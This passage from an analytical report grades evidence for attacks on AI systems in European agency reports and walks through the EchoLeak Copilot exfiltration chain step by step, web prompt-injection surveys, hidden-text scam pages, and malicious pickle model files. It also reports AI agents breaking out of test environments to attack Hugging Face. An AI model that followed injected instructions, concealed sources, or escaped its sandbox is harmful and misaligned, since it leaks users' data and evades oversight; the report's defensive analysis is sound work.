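In the ninth case, CERT-EU could not determine how the attacker got in, so the attack could in principle have begun anywhere. CERT-EU does not describe an AI system as the victim in any of the nine cases, and the products it names in its examples, Fortinet firewalls and Ivanti software for managing mobile phones, are not AI products. But its breakdown of how the attackers entered does not show everything they reached afterwards, so an attacker who came in through a firewall might have read an AI assistant's files without CERT-EU mentioning it.

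CERT-EU also collects what it calls malicious activity of interest, a much larger set of events that mostly concern the institutions' suppliers, partners and software. An AI component appears in this set, but only as a name in brackets. CERT-EU counts 36 incidents involving Meta products and lists five affected products: WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram, React and PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build and run AI models. If each product had at least one incident, PyTorch had between one and 32. CERT-EU gives no details, and its list of notable exploited vulnerabilities includes WhatsApp and React but not PyTorch.

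Another case involved an AI product, although CERT-EU's labels for it do not show this. In August 2025, a group known as UNC6395 stole access tokens for Salesloft Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. The group used the tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. CERT-EU calls Drift a "plug-in" and files the case under the abuse of cloud services. One could reasonably call it an attack on an AI application, but the attackers wanted the tokens, and tokens for a calendar app would have been just as useful to them. CERT-EU does not say that the attackers manipulated a model.

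CERT-EU's section on AI covers only attackers' use of it. This is weak evidence that CERT-EU saw no attacks on AI worth reporting, because the 26-page report is selective and CERT-EU never says that it looked for such attacks and found none.

### Germany's BSI

The BSI's yearly situation report for 2025 covers July 2024 to June 2025 and came out on 11 November 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025), a government answer to questions from members of parliament. Around the same time, Martin Pasbrig of the BSI's statistics unit gave a talk on the threat situation. One of his slides lists attacks on AI systems in an outlook on threat scenarios, alongside attacks that use AI and attacks on encryption with quantum computers.

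An outlook covers what an agency expects, so the slide suggests that the BSI did not see attacks on AI as a large part of its current work. The BSI may still have had cases, since the same list includes attacks that use AI, which were certainly happening in 2025.

The BSI's next report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. In its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), the BSI raises its assessment of the overall situation from "tense" to "tense to critical". AI is part of the reason, but the press coverage attributes this to things other than attacks on AI systems.

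According to *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the BSI now combines measurements of attack surfaces, attacks and damage into a single index, with 2024 set at 100 points. In the latest period the index averaged 170 points, up 50% from the previous period. Attack surfaces grew by 117%, driven by connected devices and AI, and the number of attacks by 48%.

The 117% figure measures what attackers could reach, and it combines AI with televisions and cameras in unknown proportions. It is the figure most likely to be misquoted as growth in attacks on AI. Many connected devices are confirmed to have been compromised. On an average day the BSI reports about 75,400 infected systems to internet providers, and 88% of the cases involve Android devices, mainly consumer electronics such as cheap streaming boxes. dpa-AFX relays no such count for AI systems.

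The coverage also includes two recent events in which AI was used to attack or acted as the attacker. In the summer of 2026, dpa-AFX writes, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked uninvolved third parties. One was Hugging Face, a public model hub, which agents run by OpenAI attacked in July. No malicious user was behind that attack, and it happened after the BSI's reporting period had ended. Deutschlandfunk's *BSI-Lagebericht* (2026), a radio news item, mentions that the European Commission, one of the institutions CERT-EU serves, had confirmed that somebody used AI to attack it. Nothing in the item suggests that the attackers targeted the Commission's own AI systems.

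### Switzerland and Austria

Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity (BACS) received 29,006 voluntary reports in the second half of 2025, according to its *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026). It also received 145 reports of incidents that victims were legally required to report, or one for about every 200 voluntary reports. These totals do not distinguish AI systems from other victims.

The Austrian interior ministry's yearly report, *Bericht Cybersicherheit für das Jahr 2025* (BMI, 2026), brings together more observers than most. It has sections on two military intelligence services, the government's incident response team, the national team and the teams for individual sectors, and it describes the exercises in which Austria took part. An attack on an AI system at an Austrian hospital or ministry could therefore come to light through several routes, but the table does not show whether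 one did.

The table lists which of the four grades each agency's wording supports. "No grade" means the wording does not describe an attack on an AI system.

| Agency | Period | Wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, summary | Up to February 2026 | Nobody has reported an incident of training-data poisoning | Demonstrated, because ANSSI cites an outside experiment |
| ANSSI, summary | 2022 to 2023 | Criminals compromised more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts | No grade (ordinary credential theft) |
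| ANSSI, yearly overview | 2025 | Attackers "may" alter training data | Hypothetical |
| CERT-EU, significant incidents | 2025 | Nine incidents, none described as involving an AI system | No grade |
| CERT-EU, wider collection | 2025 | PyTorch is among the targeted products | Exploited somewhere, if the incidents were real attacks on PyTorch |
| BSI, slides by Pasbrig | Late 2025 | Attacks on AI systems are in the outlook | Hypothetical |
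| BSI, situation report as relayed by dpa-AFX | July 2025 to June 2026 | Connected devices and AI have enlarged the attack surface | No grade (exposure only) |
| BACS, Switzerland | July to December 2025 | 29,006 voluntary and 145 mandatory reports of all kinds | Not assessed |
| BMI, Austria | 2025 | Situation report by several national bodies | Not assessed |

None of these entries reaches the top grade, "confirmed in an agency's own cases".

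### How much does "none known to us" prove?

ANSSI's statement is some evidence that nobody has poisoned a French model, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely ANSSI would be to hear about such an attack.

Suppose that *n* attacks of a certain kind took place among the organisations an agency serves, and that each had the same probability *d* of being detected and reported to the agency, independently of the others. A single attack goes unreported with probability 1 − *d*, so all of them go unreported with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*.

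If *d* is 5%, ten attacks would leave no trace about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). With 58 attacks the chance falls to 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. An agency that has received no reports can therefore rule out more than about 58 attacks at 95% confidence. (The 58 in the earlier calculation about ENISA's break-ins is a coincidence.) The limit changes a great deal with *d*:

| Chance that an attack is detected and reported | Largest number of attacks that zero reports cannot rule out |
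|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

No agency has published an estimate of *d* for attacks on AI, and the 5% is only an illustration. For an attack to be counted, the victim has to notice that something is wrong, work out that the AI system was involved, and report it, and the agency then has to record it as an attack on an AI system. If the chances of these four steps were 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, none of which is especially pessimistic, *d* would be 5% and 19 out of 20 attacks would be missing from the agency's count.

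For training-data poisoning, the first two steps are probably much harder than this. Even when a poisoned model behaves oddly, its owner will tend to blame the ordinary unreliability of language models.

The calculation also covers only organisations that would report to the agency. Many French companies use models trained by foreign developers. If someone poisoned one of these models, the developer would be best placed to find out but would have no obvious reason to tell ANSSI, even though the attack could harm French users.

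### Few attackers or poor detection?

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attackers rarely target AI systems or that their attacks go unnoticed. Both are probably true to some extent, and agencies' own reports contain evidence for each.

The main reason to think that few attackers target AI systems is that ordinary attacks still work well. Seven of CERT-EU's nine significant incidents began with an exploited vulnerability. ANSSI reports that in late 2025, more than 6,200 systems in France still had the main vulnerabilities that attackers had been exploiting since 2023 and 2024. Data poisoning is unattractive for most purposes because the attacker has to prepare long in advance and cannot be sure that the target will ever train on the planted data.

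Agencies are also reasonably good at finding some hidden attacks. In 2025, ANSSI observed attackers exploiting a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software from the end of June, before the first public report of large-scale exploitation on 18 July. If attackers were regularly using AI assistants to get into ministries, an investigator would probably have traced at least one intrusion back to an assistant.

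There is also a strong argument that poor detection explains the small number of confirmed cases. In the February 2025 press release, ANSSI warned that the root cause of an error or unexpected behaviour in an AI is particularly difficult to find, which makes a suspected attack harder to investigate and repair. It advised organisations to design their systems to cope with prolonged doubts about an AI component.

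Investigators have trouble with conventional attacks too. In one of its nine most serious cases, CERT-EU could not explain how the attacker got in. ANSSI describes an attacker who patched three vulnerabilities after exploiting them, so that the victim's scans showed the devices as up to date. It also warns that victims who hastily shut down compromised systems may erase the evidence.

The higher *d* is, the more zero reports help to decide between the two explanations. If *d* is 5%, the probability of zero reports is about 90% in a world with two attacks and 8% in a world with 50, so zero reports favour the first world by a factor of nearly 12. If *d* is 1%, the probabilities are 98% and 61%, and the factor is only 1.6. Somebody who thought the two worlds equally likely before hearing from the agency should then still give the world with 50 attacks a probability of about 38%.

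For training-data poisoning, *d* is more likely to be near or below 1% than near 5%, so ANSSI's statement is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. The attack's difficulty and lack of an obvious payoff are better reasons to think it is rare. For attacks with visible effects, such as ransomware on a server that runs AI software, *d* should be much higher, but the agencies have not said whether they know of any.

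CERT-EU recorded nine significant incidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024. It says that it cannot explain the change, and it does not interpret the fall as a reduction in threats or a sign of better defences. If CERT-EU does not infer safety from fewer incidents among constituents it monitors closely, others should hesitate to infer it from a low number of recorded attacks on AI systems and supply chains, which are much harder to see.

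### What if the attacks are not independent?

The formula assumes that each attack has a separate chance of being discovered, but real attacks often come in campaigns. Suppose five campaigns hit 20 different organisations each, and every victim in a campaign sees the same traces, so either all of them notice or none do. If each campaign has a 5% chance of discovery, the probability that all five stay hidden is 0.95^5, or about 77%. For 100 independent attacks with the same 5% chance each, it would be about 0.6%. Zero reports would therefore be strong evidence against 100 independent attacks, but would be unsurprising if the same number of victims came from five campaigns.

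This is an extreme case. In practice, when a campaign has 20 victims, 20 security teams have a chance to notice it, and once one does, the others know what to look for. A large campaign is therefore more likely to be discovered than a single attack, although the agency may not hear about it until the first team notices.

The assumption that *d* is the same for every attack matters at least as much. If half of all attacks had a 10% chance of discovery and the other half could not be discovered at all, the average would still be 5%, but zero reports would put no limit on the number of undetectable attacks. Since the most skilled attackers are also the hardest to catch, the limit of 58 is best read as a limit on attacks of average visibility, and it may well not cover attacks by state espionage services.

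### Reporting duties

European law is starting to require more organisations to report incidents, which could raise *d*. Regulation 2023/2841 already requires the EU's own institutions to report significant incidents, so CERT-EU's nine cases do not depend on voluntary reporting.

The most important law for companies and public bodies in the member states is the NIS2 Directive, which applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause, so it would probably mention a hijacked AI assistant. But the duty applies only to incidents that cause, or could cause, serious disruption or considerable damage, and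 an assistant that leaks one contract may not qualify.

NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. In his slides from late 2025, Pasbrig still lists rapid transposition into German law as a goal, and the German law came into force in December 2025. Readers in France or Austria would have to check the status of their own national law.

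The Cyber Resilience Act puts the reporting duty on manufacturers instead of victims. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell digital products in Europe have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and significant incidents affecting their products' security to national response teams such as the one at ANSSI. Most of the Act's other requirements, including the duty to identify and document a product's components, apply from 11 December 2027.

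Reporting under the Act could help most with attacks that victims do not notice. The maker of a workplace assistant may see the same hidden instruction at several customers, while each customer sees only a strange answer. The maker would then have to report the attack if it regarded the weakness as a vulnerability. It might instead argue that text can mislead any language model and that its product has no particular flaw. The Act will generally not cover a model uploaded to a public hub for free and without any commercial activity.

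The AI Act also requires incident reports, but its reporting duties are poorly suited to the attacks discussed here. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report theirs to national authorities. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

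For high-risk systems, a serious incident means harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Theft of a company's drawings through its AI assistant would not normally qualify. Even when a report goes to the AI Office or a market authority, the national cybersecurity agency may not see it.

Even a reporting law that everyone obeyed would not help victims notice an attack or connect it to the AI system. In the four-step example, if a legal duty raised the chance that a victim reports a recognised attack from 50% to 90%, the overall probability would rise from 5% to 9%. Zero reports would then rule out more than about 31 attacks, instead of 58.

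## Demonstrations and disclosed flaws: prompt injection against workplace assistants

The agencies' own cases contain no confirmed attack on a workplace assistant. Most public knowledge of such attacks comes from researchers, who attack a product, report the flaw to its maker and publish an account once the maker has fixed it. These accounts can show that an attack works, but not that anyone else has used it.

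### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

A language model receives its instructions and any emails as one continuous text. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. An instruction inside an email can therefore influence the predictions in the same way as the developer's instructions.

In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, compares prompt injection with an older problem. Websites query their databases in SQL, and on a carelessly built site a visitor could type SQL into a form and have the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because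 a model handles everything it receives as text and predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

Developers can still make attacks less likely to work. They can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the attacker and can be tricked into using them for the attacker's benefit.

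### How a confused model leaks files

A chatbot that reads a hostile web page may give a wrong answer, but it has little to leak if it has access to nothing else. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions for a leak: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to get data out.

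A workplace assistant meets the first two conditions by design. It is useful because it can read the company's files, and the mail it reads includes mail from strangers. Preventing it from sending email may not remove the third condition, because it may still be able to show an image in its answer. To show the image, the employee's browser sends the image's full address to a web server. If the assistant has written a password into that address, whoever runs the server can read the password in the server's log.

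David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer. Under this rule, a model processing text from someone should have only that person's rights. This would stop most leaks of this kind, but an assistant that followed the rule strictly could not compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's internal price list, which is the sort of task people buy an assistant for.

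### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both sides published on 11 June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' account, on which Willison's post of the same name comments. The attack worked as follows:

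1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains only text. Its instructions seem to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets the email through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The email tells its reader to take the most sensitive information available and add it to the web address of an image. Copilot includes this image in its answer. It would normally remove an outside address, but the attacker has asked for a less common notation that Copilot fails to recognise.
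4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security rule allows images only from approved sites, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches outside pages on request.
5. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the information in it.

The email also included an instruction to the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list the email among its sources. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

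The second step depends on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email from among thousands. Search systems of this kind usually turn each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email would match few questions, so Ravia and his colleagues wrote a long one. It repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as staff induction and leave of absence, so that a wide range of questions would each match some part of it.

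They also considered a subtler method, in which an attacker adds random misspellings to copies of one instruction so that the copies might appear to cover many topics. Using a public OpenAI model, they found that such misspellings could reduce the measured similarity between two versions of a text to 0.7, where 1 means identical. They expected a language model to understand both versions. They did not use this method against Copilot because they did not know how its search worked.

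#### What could have leaked

EchoLeak is a "zero-click" flaw, meaning that the victim does not have to click on a link or open an attachment, but they do have to use Copilot. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) includes this requirement in its description of the attack, along with the assumption that the email gets past the spam filter. The attacker could not choose when the leak happened and had only limited influence over the subject.

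According to Ravia, anything in Copilot's context, the text the model used to write its answer, could have leaked. This included the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation, but not the whole mailbox at once. An attacker might have gained nothing of value from an employee's question about the canteen's opening hours, but a leak after a question about a planned merger could have seriously harmed the company.

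#### Was anybody harmed?

No account of EchoLeak names a victim. Ravia writes that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in this denial, and Ravia does not explain how the company checked. But Microsoft was unusually well placed to check, because the final version of the attack sent the stolen data through Microsoft's own Teams service. The company could have searched its records for requests to suspicious addresses, as far back as it kept them. The denial is therefore better evidence than silence from a company that keeps no records of what its assistant does, though such a search would have missed an attacker who sent the data out by another route.

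EchoLeak's reputation is somewhat bigger than this record supports. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. They also write that researchers found it privately and that Microsoft's fix prevented harm. "Real-world" refers to the product, which thousands of companies were using, rather than to an attack on any of them. This report grades EchoLeak as "demonstrated". Aim Security also sold protection against this type of attack, so its descriptions of the flaw call for some caution, though this is no reason to doubt its technical account.

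Boutemeur and colleagues also misdescribe EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, in ENISA's 2025 edition. They give as an example the "critical remote code execution vulnerability discovered in Langflow or Microsoft 365 Copilot". Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine. EchoLeak only made Copilot disclose information, and Aim Labs claims no more than that in the cited article.

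### Ordinary flaws in AI products

AI products are also vulnerable to the same programming errors as other software. One way to distinguish attacks that exploit these errors from prompt injection is to ask whether they would still work if the model ignored the attacker's text. EchoLeak would have failed at the third step. An attack on a server that runs anyone's code without requiring a password would succeed even with the model switched off.

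The distinction matters for repairs because a programmer can usually remove an ordinary error for good, but nobody can patch a model so that it reliably separates instructions from data. EchoLeak involved both kinds of flaw, since it combined a prompt injection with a gap in a link filter and an overly permissive Teams service. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip the unusual links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from reading outside messages at all. These changes block the routes that Aim Labs used to get data out, but they do not stop the model from following a stranger's instructions if it reads them.

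#### Langflow

Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had an ordinary software flaw. ENISA describes it without giving an identifier, but the description fits CVE-2025-3248. Langflow checked Python code that users submitted, and the check could run that code. It did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the internet could run code on it. Such a server may well store the keys to a company's language models and databases.

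ENISA understates the evidence on the Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by saying only that somebody "discovered" it. In May 2025, within ENISA's reporting period, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue does not name victims, but the listing is enough to raise Langflow from "demonstrated", the grade that ENISA's wording alone supports, to "exploited somewhere". The exploitation counts as an attack on an AI system because Langflow is a component for building AI applications, but the attackers did not need to know anything about language models.

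#### Model Context Protocol servers

An MCP server is a connector that lets a model, for example, search a calendar or query a database. ANSSI warns about flaws in these connectors but does not distinguish between two different problems.

CVE-2025-6514 was an ordinary software flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could run commands on the computer of a user who connected to it. Researchers published the flaw in 2025, so it counts as "demonstrated".

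An MCP server that works as intended can also carry a prompt injection. Suppose a customer hides instructions in a support ticket, and an employee's assistant reads the ticket through an MCP server. If the assistant can also post to a public website through a second server, the attacker has a way to get data out. Each server might pass a security review on its own, because the danger comes from the combination.

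### The "ChatGPT" flaw that was not OpenAI's

CVE-2024-27564 is the most misleading item in ENISA's paragraph. Boutemeur and colleagues describe the faulty code as "used within OpenAI's ChatGPT system", but the official record contradicts this.

MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), an entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities, attributes the vulnerable code to the GitHub user dirk1983, who published it in a repository called "chatgpt". The entry warns that this name is misleading. The flaw is in a single file that fetches pictures from other websites, and is rated medium severity (5.8 out of 10).

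The mistake probably comes from the first version of the entry. The change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) shows that in March 2024 the description placed the flaw in "ChatGPT commit f9f4bbc". Someone who did not follow the link to dirk1983's repository would naturally have taken this to mean OpenAI's ChatGPT.

A year later, the security company Veriti reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and the confusion spread quickly:

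- On 18 March 2025, Paganini (2025), in *ChatGPT SSRF bug quickly becomes a favorite attack vector*, relayed Veriti's report as an account of attacks through a flaw in ChatGPT on American financial and government organisations.
- On 19 March, ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) pointed out that the software was separate from OpenAI's ChatGPT.
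- On 20 March, MITRE updated its entry, which now names dirk1983.

ENISA published its report in October 2025, more than six months after the correction, and version 1.2 still has the error. The corrected text was also available in Europe, in *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, with the same modification date of 20 March.

The claim of active exploitation is also weak. According to ThaiCERT, Veriti recorded 10,479 attempts in a week, all from one IP address. That is about one attempt a minute, a rate that a simple script on one computer could produce. An attempt can succeed only if the target runs dirk1983's program, and a script that tries every address it can find will mostly reach servers that do not run it. Veriti also reported that 35% of affected organisations lacked adequate protection because of badly configured firewalls and similar systems,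 but this does not establish that they ran the program or that anyone broke in.

In the official entry, CISA lists the state of exploitation as "poc", meaning a proof of concept exists. This assessment dates from March 2024, a year before Veriti's observations, so it neither confirms nor refutes them. Without a report of a successful attack, "demonstrated" is the right grade, and the case is not evidence of an attack on OpenAI.

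### Prompt injections on the public web

Since late 2025, several groups have searched for prompt injections outside the laboratory. They have mostly looked at public web pages, because anyone can collect these in bulk. An attack like EchoLeak would arrive in a company's mailboxes, which outsiders cannot search.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They then excluded pages that only discussed the subject, such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

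Security teams would not call most of these injections attacks. In the Common Crawl part, website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 to detect AI visitors. Roughly 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. For example, hundreds of pages on one website contained instructions for models to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source.

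The count has errors in both directions. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that used phrases on their list, so they would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which was worded like a normal request to a colleague. They also automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page. Headers held 5,408 of the injections, but many AI tools probably pass only the page's text to the model, which would then never see them.

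Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such injections work by having 13 models summarise web pages in four formats, in 5,200 trials. When given plain text, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the models could detect that the instruction was in an odd place.

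Such low rates offer less protection than they seem to, because an attacker can try again. If each reading of a hostile text had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 readings would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A text that fails once will probably fail again on the same model, so an attacker would have to vary the wording. But the tested injections were cruder than what a determined attacker would write.

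#### Are attackers becoming more interested?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, in which the Gemini model sorted the matches and people checked the results. The researchers found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI away. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

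Google's researchers found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and these were unsophisticated. The example they describe was a website author's experiment. Other pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work. The researchers did not find significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

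The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category includes experiments, so part of the rise might come from more people testing an idea they had read about. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, which seems reasonable, but its figures are weak evidence for that.

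Another security company, Forcepoint, published its findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw signs that some of the people behind the injections shared tools.

#### The scam advertisement

The clearest case of criminal intent is a web page that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some used text of zero size or white text on a white background, and others assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. The scammers apparently hoped to deceive the automated systems that check advertisements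 before publication.

Unit 42 concluded in March 2026 that attackers were "actively weaponizing" prompt injection on the web. In the same article, it says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use. Unit 42 also rates the severity of injections by the attacker's intent, because it has little information about which ones worked. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if it works on no model.

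The article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. The note is benign, but it is also web page text that tries to direct a model's behaviour. Counting such texts is therefore a poor way to measure attacks unless someone also determines each author's intent.

### How the agencies word the threat

The four agencies whose wording is easiest to compare differ over whether prompt injection is a possibility, a demonstrated flaw or something that already happens.

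| Agency | Wording | What the wording supports |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, February 2026 | Systems "could" be vulnerable when people query them | Possible |
| ENISA, October 2025 | Somebody "discovered" flaws, and researchers "identified" proofs of concept | Demonstrated |
| NCSC (David C), December 2025 | Attacks are "regularly reported", and a wave of breaches "may follow" | Reported, by researchers or victims |
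| BSI, July 2023 and late 2025 | An intrinsic weakness of language models in applications; attacks on AI systems are part of the outlook | A permanent weakness, with attacks still to come |

ANSSI is the most cautious, and its description does not quite match prompt injection. It describes injecting "false information" to alter an answer, or retrieving confidential information about a user's account. False information can mislead a model without giving it instructions. The chapter on AI as a target never mentions hidden instructions in an email, although ANSSI published it eight months after EchoLeak became public.

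ENISA chose the better example but did not explain it. Boutemeur and colleagues report that Copilot had a critical flaw, but not that an email could trigger it. Their paragraph on AI as a target does not use the term "prompt injection", and the closest thing it mentions is the Rules File Backdoor.

In July 2023 the BSI publicly warned about indirect prompt injection, in a document whose title calls it an "intrinsic" weakness of language models built into applications. David C reached much the same view two and a half years later. Both texts describe a weakness in the technology, which can exist even if no attacker has exploited it. The late-2025 slide by the BSI's Martin Pasbrig is consistent with this reading, since it places attacks on AI systems in the outlook.

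David C comes closest to calling the threat real, but his phrase "regularly reported" could cover both researchers' demonstrations and malicious use. His post is mainly advice to developers, and it warns only that breaches may follow, as they did with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. The warning became stronger as others repeated it. *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, from the British industry association ADS, reports that breaches could exceed those of the 2010s, whereas David C writes only of a "similar" wave.

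None of these texts mentions the measurements on the public web. Most were not yet available, since Unit 42's larger survey and the studies by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues appeared in March and April 2026. Unit 42 had reported the scam advertisement two months before ANSSI's summary appeared, but ANSSI does not mention it.

### Realised, or mostly demonstrated?

People who call prompt injection a realised threat can point to the scam page, where a criminal seeking profit took some care to hide instructions for an AI system. That is enough for the grade "exploited somewhere", which does not require the attack to succeed. They can also point out that Copilot was vulnerable from at least January to May 2025, while thousands of companies relied on it, and that a company might never find out that its assistant had leaked a document.

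The counterargument is that nobody has identified a victim. Aim Labs attacked Copilot as a test, Unit 42 cannot confirm that the scammers deceived anything, and Google found mainly pranks and experiments. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted came from website owners, many of whom wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. Ransomware has named victims, some of whom went bankrupt, so a threat report that put these injections alongside it would mislead readers.

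Much of the disagreement disappears if one considers attacks through web pages separately from attacks on workplace assistants. These studies found a low level of malicious prompt injection on web pages and confirmed no successful attacks, so "exploited somewhere" is technically correct but easy to misread. The public evidence supports only "demonstrated" for an attack that steals an organisation's files through its workplace assistant. EchoLeak is strong evidence that such an attack was practical against a leading product, but weak evidence about how often anyone tries. The web studies add little on that question, because an attacker who wants one company's contracts would email that company rather than publish a web page and wait.

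## Scans of public repositories: malicious models and packages

Anyone can download the public models on Hugging Face and check them, whereas outsiders can't search a company's mailboxes for hidden instructions. Security companies and researchers have been checking these models since at least 2023. Their totals range from a few dozen malicious models to 352,000 suspicious "issues", mainly because they count different things.

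### How loading a model can run code

A trained model in a computer's memory is a collection of objects, mostly large tables of weights. Serialisation turns these objects into a file that people can store or share. When somebody loads the file, the software deserialises it, rebuilding the objects in memory.

Python programmers often serialise objects with pickle, a module that comes with the language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, such as creating a table or calling a function with certain arguments. Rebuilding a complicated object often requires a function from its own library, but the file can call almost any function on the computer, including functions that start other programs. If an attacker adds such a call to a model file, Python starts the attacker's program while loading the file, before the user has used the model.

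Python carries out each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it, without first checking the whole file. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher compares this process to an interpreter. Hugging Face warns about the danger in its documentation. Pickle is still common, partly because PyTorch stores models as pickle inside a ZIP archive. According to Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, more than 80% of the models the company evaluated contained pickled code.

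SafeTensors and GGUF, two newer formats, store only weights and descriptive information. A file in these formats cannot call a function, so loading it does not run an attacker's code unless the loading software has a flaw. The formats do not protect a user who also runs a Python script from the repository. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that even without pickle, some TensorFlow models can read files or open network connections, using operations that TensorFlow provides for ordinary work.

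Another solution is to keep pickle but restrict the functions it may call. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Deciding which functions to allow is difficult. Ali and Case compared scanners on a published test set. PickleBall, which permits only the functions that a library is known to need, blocked all 84 malicious models but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

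### Flagged models and malicious models

Most scanners read a model's file without loading it and look for functions that an attacker might use. This is fast but produces many false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. In Ali and Case's comparison, two popular scanners each flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models for using *getattr*, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name.

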